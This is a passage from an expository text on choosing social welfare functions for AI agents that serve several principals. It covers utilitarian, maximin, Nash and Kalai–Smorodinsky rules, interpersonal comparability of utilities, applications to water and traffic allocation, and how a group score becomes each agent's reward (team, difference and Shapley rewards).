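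The argument needs both conditions. *Social Choice and Welfare*, a set of lecture slides (Endriss, 2006), compares payoffs of (2, 4) with (8, 3). Swapping (8, 3) gives (3, 8), which is better for both people than (2, 4), yet a rule that only minimised the gap between payoffs would choose (2, 4). Allowing lotteries can also change the choice. If Ruth and Karim could use a weighted coin, maximin applied to expected payoffs would select (1, 11) with a one-third chance and (15, 10) otherwise. Each would then expect about 10.3, slightly more than the 10 Karim gets at (15, 10), but their combined expected payoff would fall from 25 to about 20.7.

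### Harsanyi's case for the sum

The best-known mathematical argument for utilitarian welfare is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which Wojtowicz and colleagues used to justify their weighted sums. *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out its premises in full. Each person's preferences over lotteries and the social ranking must follow expected utility, which means that a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible results. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. If somebody prefers one lottery and nobody prefers the other, society must prefer the first, which makes all the weights positive. There must also be enough possible outcomes for people's utilities to vary independently.

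The concert game shows why these premises lead to a sum. A planner who follows expected utility has to score the fair coin halfway between the two concerts. Utilitarian welfare does this, scoring the concerts 5 and 4 and the coin 4.5. Nash welfare scores both concerts 4 but the coin 4.5, so it violates the premise about the social ranking. Only a weighted sum gives every mixture of outcomes the right intermediate score.

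According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof of his theorem contained a mistake, but later authors gave correct ones. The theorem yields a weighted sum, and making the weights equal requires a further condition. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the premise about unanimous preferences is violated only slightly, the resulting rule is still close to a weighted sum.

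Some economists reject the premises. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients who need it equally. Total welfare is the same whoever gets it, so the expected-utility premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin is fairer because it gives both a chance. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites his paper on the theorem's implications for equity, and work by Amartya Sen and John Weymark on its ethical meaning. Sen and Weymark doubted that the utilities in the theorem measure wellbeing, since these utilities come from choices among gambles and may partly reflect how cautious someone is.

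Another objection applies to any sum of welfare, however one derives it. Adding up different people's welfare allows one person's gain to outweigh another's loss, even though the person who loses may get nothing back. This differs from having a tooth drilled to avoid worse pain later, where the same person suffers and benefits. John Rawls argued that utilitarianism fails to take this separateness of persons seriously. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than other people lose by it, so maximising the sum would mean sacrificing everybody to the monster.

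Even a very slight utility monster can get almost everything under utilitarian welfare. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) describes cases like this one. Karim can have 1 and leave Ruth with 0, Ruth can have 1 and leave Karim with 0.01, or they can choose any mixture of these outcomes. Utilitarian welfare picks Ruth's best outcome because its total is 1.01 instead of 1. Nash welfare and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both give each person about a half.

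Utilitarians can reply that people usually benefit less from each extra unit of a resource as they get more of it, so maximising total welfare tends to spread resources out. They can also point out that other rules impose losses on some people for the sake of others. Under maximin, for example, Ruth gives up 2 points at the concert so that Karim can gain 1. This second reply is a good answer to anyone who objects to all trade-offs between people. It's less convincing in the slight monster example, where Karim loses nearly everything and the total is only about half a per cent higher than with an equal split.

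Maximising the sum of welfare poses a more practical problem for agents that serve different principals. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that it can leave a party worse off than it would be without an agreement. If one deal gives two parties 10 and −1 and another gives them 4 each, maximising the sum means choosing the first, but the party that gets −1 would do better to refuse it.

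### Rawls's case for the worst-off

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, retells this as a game. A player called the Dæmon designs a world, and an opponent called the Angel then decides which of its inhabitants the Dæmon will become. The Angel will choose the worst-off inhabitant, so the Dæmon should make that inhabitant as well off as possible. Someone who could be either Ruth or Karim and prepared for the worst would choose Stravinsky, because it guarantees 2.

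Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend the sum. If someone is equally likely to be Ruth or Karim, Bach has an expected payoff of 2.5 and Stravinsky has 2, so a self-interested person would choose Bach. In Cousins's game, this corresponds to an Angel who has to pick an inhabitant at random. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning such probabilities, and that they wouldn't gamble with their whole lives when they could secure an acceptable minimum. Cousins notes that Nozick considered this too averse to risk.

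Rawls's reply is much stronger when the choice is about a constitution than when it is about a single event such as a concert, because he proposed his principle for a society's basic institutions. He also measured people's positions by goods such as income and opportunities. Papers that apply "Rawlsian" welfare to the payoffs in a game use his formula without most of the reasoning behind it.

Maximin can also impose very large losses on everyone except the worst-off person. Suppose one policy gives 999 people a welfare level of 50 and one person a level of 10, while another gives all 1,000 people a level of 10.1. Maximin selects the second policy, which leaves each of the 999 people 39.9 points worse off so that one person gains 0.1. Cousins shows that one way of deriving maximin assumes that some transfer to a worse-off person is an improvement however much welfare is lost in the transfer.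 None of the 999 ends up as badly off as the one person would have been, as a defender of maximin could reply, but this reply gives no weight to how many people lose or how much they lose.

Maximin also ties (12, 12) with (12, 30), because the lowest level is 12 in both. A refinement called leximin breaks this tie by comparing the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. Endriss gives the example of four people at levels 0, 6, 24 and 25, which leximin ranks above 0, 6, 20 and 29 because the third worst-off person has 24 rather than 20. However, he presents a theorem that no single numerical score can represent leximin for all possible welfare levels, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants to use leximin as a reward.

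### Rules between the sum and the minimum

Between utilitarian welfare and maximin lies a family of rules called power means. Cousins gives the formula as

M_p = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + w_n x_n^p)^(1/p),

where x₁ to x_n are people's welfare levels, which cannot be negative, and w₁ to w_n are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, p = 1 gives the average. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes in the same order as Nash welfare when the disagreement point is zero. As p falls without limit, the formula approaches the minimum.

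If Ruth and Karim can use a coin with any weighting, each exponent recommends a particular chance of Bach:

| Exponent p | Chance of Bach | Ruth's expected payoff | Karim's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 24% | 2.49 | 1.76 |
| −10 | 4% | 2.08 | 1.96 |
| limit (minimum) | 0% | 2 | 2 |

For exponents p up to 0.5, the best coin makes Ruth's expected payoff 2^(1/(1−p)) times Karim's. Above 0.5, the formula gives a ratio greater than 4, which is unattainable even if they choose Bach with certainty. Without a coin, Bach ranks higher for every positive exponent, Stravinsky ranks higher for every negative exponent, and the two tie at 0.

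Every exponent below 1 gives extra weight to gains for worse-off people, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Such rules satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer that narrows the gap between two people without changing their total is an improvement. For example, moving from (2, 6) to (4, 4) leaves the sum at 8 but raises the product from 12 to 16. A power mean can avoid the extremes of utilitarian welfare and maximin, but the designer has to choose the exponent. Choosing −1 instead of 0 halves Ruth's chance of hearing Bach.

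### Nash's axioms and their price

John Nash argued for the product in 1950 by listing properties, or axioms, that a solution to a bargaining problem should have. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* names four:

- Pareto optimality: nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- Invariance: changing the unit or zero point of one person's payoffs doesn't change the outcome.
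- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: taking away options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

Only the product of gains has all four, provided that the parties can use lotteries to mix outcomes.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) later derived Nash welfare in a different way, for a learning system whose policy affects several stakeholders with different reward functions. The paper uses four axioms for ranking policies. The first three are Pareto optimality, anonymity (relabelling the stakeholders changes nothing), and continuity (if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two ties with it). The fourth is that the ranking of any two policies depends only on the ratio by which each stakeholder's total reward changes between them. The paper proves that if each state offers at least four actions, every rule meeting these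 axioms ranks policies in the same order as Nash welfare.

The theorem depends mostly on the condition about ratios, as the concert game shows. Moving from (2, 2) to (4, 1) doubles Ruth's payoff and halves Karim's, and so does moving from (1, 4) to (2, 2). Under the condition, we must therefore judge both moves the same way. If both were improvements, (4, 1) would rank above (1, 4), and if both made things worse, it would rank below. Anonymity requires those two outcomes to tie, so neither move can change welfare. Bach and Stravinsky must therefore tie, as they do under the product. Anyone who thinks that Ruth's gain of 2 points outweighs Karim's loss of 1 has to reject the condition, so a committed utilitarian won't accept the theorem's conclusion.

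Mandal and Gan also prove that, with n stakeholders, the best policy under Nash welfare gives everyone at least 1/n of what they would get under maximin, so the guarantee weakens as n grows. Their bound on the welfare lost during learning grows exponentially with n for Nash welfare but not for maximin. The exponential growth is less serious than it sounds, because they measure the loss in the raw product, whose highest possible value also grows exponentially.

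The main objection to Nash welfare is that it depends on the disagreement point. Suppose Ruth has a recording at home that gives her a payoff of 1 if she and Karim fail to agree. The product of gains is now highest with a 75 per cent chance of Bach instead of 50 per cent. If Karim has the recording instead, the product is highest when Stravinsky is certain. The concerts are as enjoyable as before, but the person with the better alternative gets a better deal. A landlord with many applicants would gain in the same way over a tenant with nowhere else to live. Principals would also have a reason to damage one another's alternatives before their agents negotiate.

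Supporters of Nash welfare can reply that an agreement has to beat each party's alternative or it won't last. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* adds that the Nash solution emerges from a model in which very patient bargainers take turns making offers. This helps explain why self-interested agents might settle on it, but it doesn't show that it is fair. A designer could instead measure gains from a baseline that everyone considers fair, but people would first have to agree on one.

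Nash's independence axiom is also controversial. Suppose Ruth and Karim can have 75 points each, or 100 for one and nothing for the other, or any lottery over these. Nash welfare selects 75 each. If a new option gives Ruth 100 and Karim 70, Nash welfare selects it, so Karim loses 5 points because more became possible. As *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) explains, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom with one that prevents such losses. With the new option available, their solution gives each about 77 points.

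The replacement has a drawback, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on the best outcome each party could get, even if nobody would agree to it. Stastny and colleagues compare the four main rules on three disputed properties. All four are impartial and Pareto-optimal, though maximin is Pareto-optimal only with an added tie-breaking requirement.

| | Rescaling one person's payoffs changes nothing | Unchosen options change nothing | Better options never make anyone worse off |
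|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes |
| Maximin | no | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian | no | yes | no |

Experiments provide some evidence about which rules people find fair. Steinerberger cites an experiment in which participants preferred something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than to Nash's. *Intuitions of Compromise* describes an earlier study by Ken Binmore and colleagues, who found it harder to push participants towards the utilitarian answer than towards others. Such findings may help predict which rules people will accept, though a popular rule can still be unfair.

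### When a penalty for inequality makes things worse

A welfare function that penalises inequality heavily can favour outcomes that are better for nobody. If welfare is the total minus b times the gap between two people, (12, 12) scores 24 and (12, 30) scores 42 − 18b. The equal outcome therefore ranks higher whenever b is above 1, even though one person is 18 points worse off and the other is no better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

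For two people, the formula is equivalent to

(1 + b) × the lower welfare level + (1 − b) × the higher one.

If b is 0, the score is the sum of the two people's welfare. If b is 1, it is twice the worse-off person's welfare. If b is above 1, the better-off person's welfare has a negative weight, so the score rises when that person is harmed.

In an example from Endriss, Ann and Bob are dividing a piano, a vase, a carpet and a lawnmower. Ann values the piano at 10 and everything else at 0, while Bob values every item at 5. Giving Ann the piano and Bob the rest yields 10 for Ann and 15 for Bob. To make them equal at 10 each, Ann must also take an item she doesn't want, such as the lawnmower. An inequality-averse welfare function ranks this equal division higher if b is above 1.

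Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value among several. On this view, (12, 12) is better in one respect but not overall, which amounts to keeping b below 1. Any b between one third and 1 still selects Stravinsky in the concert game without levelling down. Egalitarians might also say that inequality harms people by causing resentment or giving the rich power over the poor. If so, that harm should already appear in the welfare levels, so a separate penalty risks counting it twice.

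The safe range for b can shrink as a group grows. If the penalty adds up the gaps between every pair of people, raising the best-off person's welfare by one point widens n − 1 gaps, so levelling down begins when b exceeds 1/(n − 1). With b at 0.1, levelling down occurs in a group of twelve but not in a group of two. Designers can keep the safe range the same for all group sizes by dividing the penalty by n − 1.

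### How often the choice matters

If the parties can toss a shared coin, the five rules agree in symmetric games, where the reverse of every possible pair of payoffs is also possible. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the two concerts give payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), and choosing between them with a fair coin gives each person 2.5 on average. This is the best outcome under maximin, Nash welfare, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and inequality-averse welfare, and it ties for best under the sum. Stastny and colleagues therefore focus on asymmetric games, where principals can reasonably train their agents on different welfare functions.

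Even in asymmetric games, the choice of welfare function can make little practical difference. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, simulated two agents travelling across maps to separate destinations. The agents could save time by cooperating at some locations, for instance to open a gate. Shedlezki and Agmon used four rules to choose among equilibria, and measured each agent's gain as the time it saved compared with travelling alone.

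In one typical setting that Shedlezki and Agmon tested, 70 per cent of locations allowed cooperation, which made tasks there about ten times faster. Where there was more than one equilibrium, total travel time exceeded the lowest possible by an average of 1.6 per cent under utilitarian welfare, about 1.7 per cent under Nash welfare, 3.5 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 4.0 per cent under maximin. If the agents travelled alone, the total was 2.7 times the lowest possible, so whether they cooperated affected travel time far more than which rule they used. Across all their settings, the average gap between maximin and utilitarian welfare ranged from about 0.5 to 7.3 percentage points and was largest on the shortest journeys.

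These gaps are small partly because no rule could have chosen a very bad equilibrium. In the setting with 70 per cent of locations, even the equilibrium with the longest total time was on average only 11 per cent above the lowest possible total. Total time also doesn't show how the agents divided the savings. In the concert game, switching from Bach to Stravinsky lowers the total by only a fifth but doubles Karim's payoff and halves Ruth's. Shedlezki and Agmon conclude that agents can adopt a shared objective without losing much individually, but their averages would not show whether one agent in each pair lost what the other gained.

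Steinerberger's worst cases are much less reassuring. He scales payoffs so that each party's best outcome is worth 1, then looks for the problem on which two rules differ most. Nash welfare and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differ most when Nash welfare gives the parties 0.5 and 1 and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them 0.67 each, so the choice of rule changes one party's payoff by a third of its maximum. Utilitarian welfare differs from both by almost twice as much in the case of the slight utility monster, where it gives one party nearly everything and the other two rules give that party about half.

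## When one group's welfare can be measured against another's

The concert game assumes that one point means as much to Karim as it does to Ruth. Neither person's preferences support this assumption, and it can change which concert a welfare function selects.

### The arbitrary zero and unit

Suppose Ruth finds hearing Stravinsky with Karim exactly as good as a coin toss between hearing Bach with him and missing him altogether. Scores of 0 for missing him, 2 for Stravinsky and 4 for Bach fit this preference, because 2 is halfway between 0 and 4. Scores of 10, 15 and 20 fit it equally well. Like Celsius and Fahrenheit, the two sets of scores differ in where the scale starts (its zero) and how much one point is worth (its unit). Ruth's preferences put Stravinsky halfway between the other two outcomes, but they don't determine the zero or the unit.

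*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that, for AI systems, two reward functions rank all possible policies identically exactly when they differ only in their zero point and unit. According to *Policy Aggregation* (2024), watching what someone does cannot reveal which of these functions is right, so the paper warns against adding up different people's reward functions.

The concert game shows why. If we multiply all of Karim's payoffs by 3, he still prefers Stravinsky to missing Ruth twice as strongly as he prefers Bach to missing her.

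| Welfare function | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Bach rescaled (4, 3) | Stravinsky rescaled (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Maximin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Inequality-averse, with b = 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Nash | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

The rescaling makes utilitarian welfare and maximin swap recommendations, although nobody's tastes have changed. The recommendation from inequality-averse welfare also switches. Nash welfare still ranks the concerts equally, because the rescaling multiplies every product by 3.

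Moving Karim's zero has a different effect. If we add 5 to all his original payoffs, Bach becomes (4, 6) and Stravinsky becomes (2, 7). Bach still has the higher sum, 10 to 9, but maximin now selects Bach too, because Ruth is now the worse-off person at both concerts. Utilitarian welfare therefore needs a common unit, and maximin needs a way to tell who is worse off. Nash welfare needs neither, as long as the disagreement point moves with the payoffs.

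### Four levels of comparability

In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a method for choosing the welfare function that an automated system should maximise when it shares out water or road space. They distinguish four levels of comparability, each defined by which changes to people's welfare numbers should not affect the ranking of outcomes. "Ordinal" means only the order of the numbers matters, and "cardinal" means the sizes of the differences matter too.

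In the table, u is a person's welfare number and every a is positive. A subscript i means the value can differ from person to person. Shilov and colleagues write everything in terms of costs, so their maximin minimises the largest cost.

| Level | Permitted change | What we can say | Welfare function that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal level | f(u), with the same increasing f for everyone | Karim is worse off than Ruth | Maximin, with an added equity condition |
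| Cardinal without comparison | aᵢu + bᵢ | Ruth gains twice as much from Bach as from Stravinsky | None, or Nash welfare once there is a benchmark outcome |
| Cardinal unit | au + bᵢ | Ruth gains more from Bach than Karim loses | A weighted sum |
| Cardinal full | au + b | Who is worse off, and who gains more | The average plus a term for inequality |

The last column gives a theorem. It assumes that the rule can rank outcomes consistently whatever people's welfare numbers are, and it uses two main axioms. The Pareto axiom requires an outcome that is better for everyone to rank higher. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on people's welfare in those two. Nash's bargaining axiom has the same name but concerns removing options from a list. An optional axiom, anonymity, requires that swapping people's names change nothing, which makes all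 the weights equal.

The results behind the theorem are much older. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no acceptable rule exists if the only information is each person's order of preference. In 1970, Amartya Sen asked what happens with richer information. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) credits Sen with the impossibility result for cardinal welfare that can't be compared between people, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers with the result for weighted sums. In 1980, Roberts worked out which rules are possible under full comparability.

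### Why each level leaves so few functions

The case for the sum under unit comparability takes only a few steps when there are two people. Each person's zero is arbitrary at this level, so we can subtract 2 from all Ruth's payoffs and 1 from all Karim's. Bach becomes (2, 0) and Stravinsky becomes (0, 1). By anonymity, (0, 1) is as good as (1, 0). Bach's (2, 0) is better than that for Ruth and no worse for Karim, so Bach must rank higher. The same steps work for any pair of outcomes and always favour the one with the larger total. (They use a slightly stronger Pareto axiom, which also covers changes that help one person and hurt nobody.)

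When welfare levels are only ordinal, their totals are meaningless. We could relabel the payoffs 1, 2 and 4 as 1, 3 and 4 for both people, which would raise Stravinsky's total from 4 to 6 and leave Bach's at 5. But any such relabelling preserves each person's rank, so the worst-off person remains the worst-off. In *Welfarist Control Design*, a later paper from the same group, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a rule that maximised the welfare of the best-off or median person would also satisfy the axioms. Maximin follows only if we add that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse. The theorem therefore requires concern for the worst-off as a separate assumption, because the lack of information doesn't imply it.

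Independence makes the extra information in cardinal welfare useless when welfare can't be compared between people. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, explain that comparing the sizes of two gains takes at least three measurements. If we look only at the two concerts, Karim has just two numbers, 1 and 2, and changing his zero and unit can turn them into 0 and 100 or any other increasing pair. Only his order of preference remains, so Arrow's impossibility result applies. Shilov and colleagues state that no rule exists at this level. Hall and colleagues state more exactly that only dictatorships, which always follow one person's preferences, remain, and that anonymity rules those out too.

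The third measurement comes from a benchmark outcome, which in the concert game can be the disagreement point. Measured from there, Bach gives Ruth twice the gain that Stravinsky does and gives Karim half the gain. These ratios stay the same however we rescale their payoffs, and Nash welfare depends only on such ratios. Using a benchmark requires a weaker independence axiom, because the ranking of two outcomes now also depends on people's welfare at the benchmark.

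Full comparability permits the most rules, including the sum, maximin, and inequality-averse welfare with a moderate penalty, but it still rules out some reasonable views. Roberts considers a society that ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally. Halving all four numbers and adding 5 shows that it must also rank (10, 10) equally with (9, 12). Doubling them and subtracting 10 shows the same for (6, 18). In each case, the better-off person gains two points for each point the worse-off person loses. The society can't require a higher ratio of gains to losses as the gap widens, though many people would want it to. The ratio does rise with the gap under the power means between the average and the minimum, but these rules need a meaningful zero, such as a life barely worth living or the absence of any agreement.

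### Ways of fixing a common scale

A planner who wants to add up people's utilities needs a common unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026) begin *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* with a remark by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that we seem to lack any "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. There are several candidates for such a measure, and each favours some people over others.

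Range normalisation scores each person's worst available outcome as 0 and their best as 1, then adds the scores. The two concerts then tie at 1.5, whatever units we start with. This method favours people with little at stake, because it gives a small preference the same weight as a large one.

*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives an example in which three selfish people have equal claims to a cake. In every available division, the first person gets less than a third and the other two share the rest equally. The table uses invented shares and assumes that a person's welfare is the square root of their share, so extra cake adds less to the welfare of someone who already has a lot.

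| First person's share | Each other person's share | Plain sum | Range-normalised sum | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.41 | 2.00 | 6 |
| 10% | 45% | 1.66 | 1.95 | 5 |
| 20% | 40% | 1.71 | 1.52 | 4 |
| 30% | 35% | 1.73 | 1.00 | 3 |

The plain sum gives the first person as much as possible, while the normalised sum gives that person nothing. The other two have little to lose because they never get less than 35 per cent, but normalisation treats the difference between 35 and 50 per cent as their whole distance from worst to best.

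Range normalisation also violates independence. Suppose the concert hall adds an organ recital worth 0 to Ruth and −8 to Karim, on the original scale. Karim's range grows from 2 points to 10, so his preference for Stravinsky over Bach shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. Bach now wins by 1.9 to 1.5, although nobody would choose the recital. Arrow objected that adding a bad option could change which option ranks first. d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection loses its force if the scale always starts at the worst imaginable outcome, but then people have to agree on what that outcome is.

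Variance normalisation divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. *MO-GRPO* (2025) uses this method to combine several reward signals when training one model, and proves that rescaling any signal then has no effect. When applied to people, the method favours those with narrow tastes. If Ruth enjoys only one of ten concerts and Karim enjoys five, and each person scores the concerts they enjoy at 1 and the rest at 0, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. Each concert Ruth enjoys then counts for 3.3 points, and each one Karim enjoys counts for 2. The result also depends on which ten concerts are listed.

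Adding up how much each person would pay to get their preferred concert favours the rich, even though money looks like a more natural unit. A rich person can offer £100 for a mild preference, while a poor person can offer only £10 for a strong one. Caradonna and Raines note that Paul Samuelson called the practice a "perversion". In their own example, it would be justified on the condition that everyone values an extra unit of some good equally, however much of it they already have. That might be roughly true of small sums among people with similar incomes.

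Giving everyone the same budget of votes avoids this bias. The Borda count is a simple version in which each person has the same set of points to hand out. In the cake example, each of the two better-off people gives 3 points to the division in which the first person gets nothing, so the majority wins however much the first person loses. d'Aspremont and Gevers conclude that the method may be decent politics but is useless for judging fairness. They think range normalisation does better, though it reaches the same answer with these four divisions. A more flexible budget, such as 100 points to spread over many decisions, would let people show which decisions matter most to them. But it would favour people who care about only a few decisions, and someone with a great deal at stake in every decision would get no extra points.

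An impartial observer could instead judge whether it is worse to be Ruth at a Stravinsky concert or Karim at a Bach concert. Arrow called such judgements extended sympathy. Unlike budgets and normalisation, they can take account of need, but they probably favour people whose lives the observer understands. A panel would depend less on any one observer's bias, but its members would need a way to merge their comparisons. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proves that under mild conditions, if the comparisons cover only levels and differences, the only method is to adopt one observer's comparisons and ignore the others'. A compromise is possible if the comparisons also have a meaningful zero.

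### The argument from everyday life

Harsanyi argued that scepticism about comparing people's welfare would rule out comparisons we make all the time by imagining ourselves in someone else's place. A parent decides which child needs comforting first, and someone with a spare ticket gives it to the friend who would enjoy it most. He also offered a theory of why this might work. If upbringing and circumstances explain why people's preferences differ, then someone who imagined having another person's whole history would also acquire that person's preferences. Everyone who did this properly would then reach the same comparisons.

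Sceptics accept that people make these judgements but deny that the judgements are factual. The economist Lionel Robbins told of an official in India who explained utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed, but could think of no observation that would prove the Brahmin wrong. Robbins concluded that treating people as equally capable of happiness was a moral assumption. D'Aspremont and Gevers, who call Harsanyi's common preference a "Holy Grail", likewise doubt that observers who strip away their personal characteristics would agree.

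A planner rarely needs an exact unit of welfare, though the sceptics seem right that preferences alone don't determine one. In the concert game, the sum selects Bach if one of Karim's original points is worth less than two of Ruth's, and Stravinsky if it is worth more. A friend of both could plausibly tell whether the rate is above or below two without knowing whether it is 0.8 or 1.3. A rough comparison would be useless only if its range included two. This helps Harsanyi's case for small groups of people who know one another, but much less for a company that has never met its million users. It also doesn't settle which welfare function to use, because maximin switches at the same threshold in the opposite direction and so disagrees with the sum on both sides of it.

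### Water, traffic and the choice of function

Shilov and colleagues apply their method to farmers who share a limited supply of irrigation water. The benefit of a given amount of water depends on the crop, the soil and the rain, and a planner can't verify what farmers say about it. Shilov and colleagues therefore assume that each farmer's welfare is cardinal but can't be compared with another's, take "no water" as the benchmark, and use Nash welfare. They drop anonymity because farmers hold different water rights, which become the exponents in the Nash product.

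If farmer i has rights cᵢ, receives xᵢ units of water and gets a benefit of qᵢ from each unit, the planner maximises the product of (qᵢxᵢ)^cᵢ over all farmers. Taking logarithms turns this into the sum of cᵢ log qᵢ + cᵢ log xᵢ. The first term doesn't depend on how the planner divides the water, so the planner can ignore the unknown qᵢ and give each farmer water in proportion to their rights.

Suppose a wheat grower has three water rights, a vegetable grower has one, and they share 100 units of water. Dividing the water by rights gives them 75 and 25 units, whatever their crops are worth. If a unit of water is worth 1 to the wheat grower and 5 to the vegetable grower, maximizing the sum of their benefits gives all the water to the vegetable grower, and maximin gives the wheat grower about 83 units. If the vegetable grower's figure is really 0.5, maximizing the sum gives all the water to the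 wheat grower, and maximin gives the wheat grower only about 33 units. Under either maximizing the sum or maximin, farmers could gain by misstating their benefits.

Shilov and colleagues observe that many places already divide water in proportion to rights, so their argument gives a rationale for a familiar rule. But it takes the rights as given. A farmer whose family never acquired any rights gets no water under this rule, and probably won't accept the difficulty of comparing benefits as a good reason. The model also assumes that each unit of water is equally useful, which is false for a crop that dies if it gets less than a certain amount.

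Their traffic example shows that the level of comparability can itself be a matter of opinion. Forty long-distance commuters and forty short-distance commuters share the last stretch of road into a city. One view is that everyone has 24 hours in a day, so their delays are fully comparable, and a planner may give long-distance commuters the faster route to make up for their earlier delay. Another view is that long-distance commuters accepted a long journey in exchange for a larger house, so delays to the two groups aren't comparable. The planner would then use Nash welfare, with uncontrolled traffic as the benchmark. With the plain sum, it makes no difference which commuters get the faster route. Measuring the delays better would not settle this disagreement, and each group has an obvious reason to prefer one of the views.

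A dispute about comparability is therefore also a dispute about which welfare function to use. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers list conditions that utilitarian welfare and leximin both satisfy, and find that the two rules differ only in the comparisons they permit. Shilov and colleagues note that designers can also work backwards, choosing the kind of fairness they want and then collecting the information it requires. Agreeing that welfare is comparable does not end the dispute. Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's sum, the range-normalised sum and Nash welfare are all sums of comparable utilities, measured in different common units. In the unit that corresponds to Nash welfare, for instance, doubling one person's gain counts the same as doubling anyone else's. A developer who accepts the theorem's axioms but declines to compare users' welfare has ruled out both the sum and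 the minimum, though they might think of this as staying neutral.

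## How a welfare function becomes an individual agent's reward

A welfare function gives one score to a whole group, but each agent learns from its own reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that tend to bring high rewards. A developer who has chosen a welfare function still has to decide what reward each agent should get.

### Dividing one score among several agents

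The simplest scheme is a shared team reward. If W is the group's score, every agent i receives

rᵢ = W.

If Ruth's and Karim's assistants meet at Bach and W is the sum, each assistant gets a reward of 5. No agent can gain by lowering the score, but the reward doesn't distinguish useful agents from useless ones. In a team of ten, an agent that does nothing gets as much as each of the nine that do the work, and an agent that does something clever gets a low reward if its teammates blunder. These accidents average out over many episodes (complete runs of the task), but they slow learning.

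The difference reward compares the group's score with what it would have been without the agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = W(what everyone did) − W(the same, but with a default in place of agent i's action).

Agent i's difference reward, Dᵢ, is the welfare score W minus the score if the agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. Nothing the agent does can change the subtracted term, so an action that raises W by 2 also raises Dᵢ by 2. Garrido-Merchán uses this to prove that difference rewards have the same equilibria as a shared reward. Their advantage is that they can be less noisy. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats the shared reward as the special case in which the developer subtracts nothing, and gives a condition under which subtracting the score without the agent makes the learning signal less variable. A common variant,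 described in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), subtracts the average score over the actions the agent might have taken. The agent then gets a positive reward only when it does better than it usually would.

Difference rewards can count joint work more than once. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents produce 4, 4 and 1 when they work alone. The first two produce 11 together, either of them produces 8 with the third, and all three produce 14 together.

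| | Output alone | Difference reward | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 4 | 6 | 5.67 |
| Second agent | 4 | 6 | 5.67 |
| Third agent | 1 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Total | 9 | 15 | 14 |

The difference rewards add up to 15, although the team produced only 14. The gap is larger in the concert game. If either assistant fails to buy a ticket, Ruth and Karim miss each other and both get 0, so each assistant has a difference reward of 5 at Bach. Those rewards add up to 10, but the total welfare is only 5. This overcounting does no harm if each agent only tries to raise its own reward, but it matters if someone uses the difference rewards to divide a real budget.

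Shapley shares, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always add up to the group's score. To calculate them, imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, record how much each adds when it arrives, and average over every possible order. If v(C) is the score that a subgroup C achieves while everyone else takes the default action, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

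where the sum runs over every subgroup C that leaves out i, |C| is its size and n is the number of agents. At Bach, each assistant's share is 2.5. The calculation covers 2^(n−1) subgroups for each agent, or 524,288 in a team of twenty, so developers usually estimate it from a random sample of orders.

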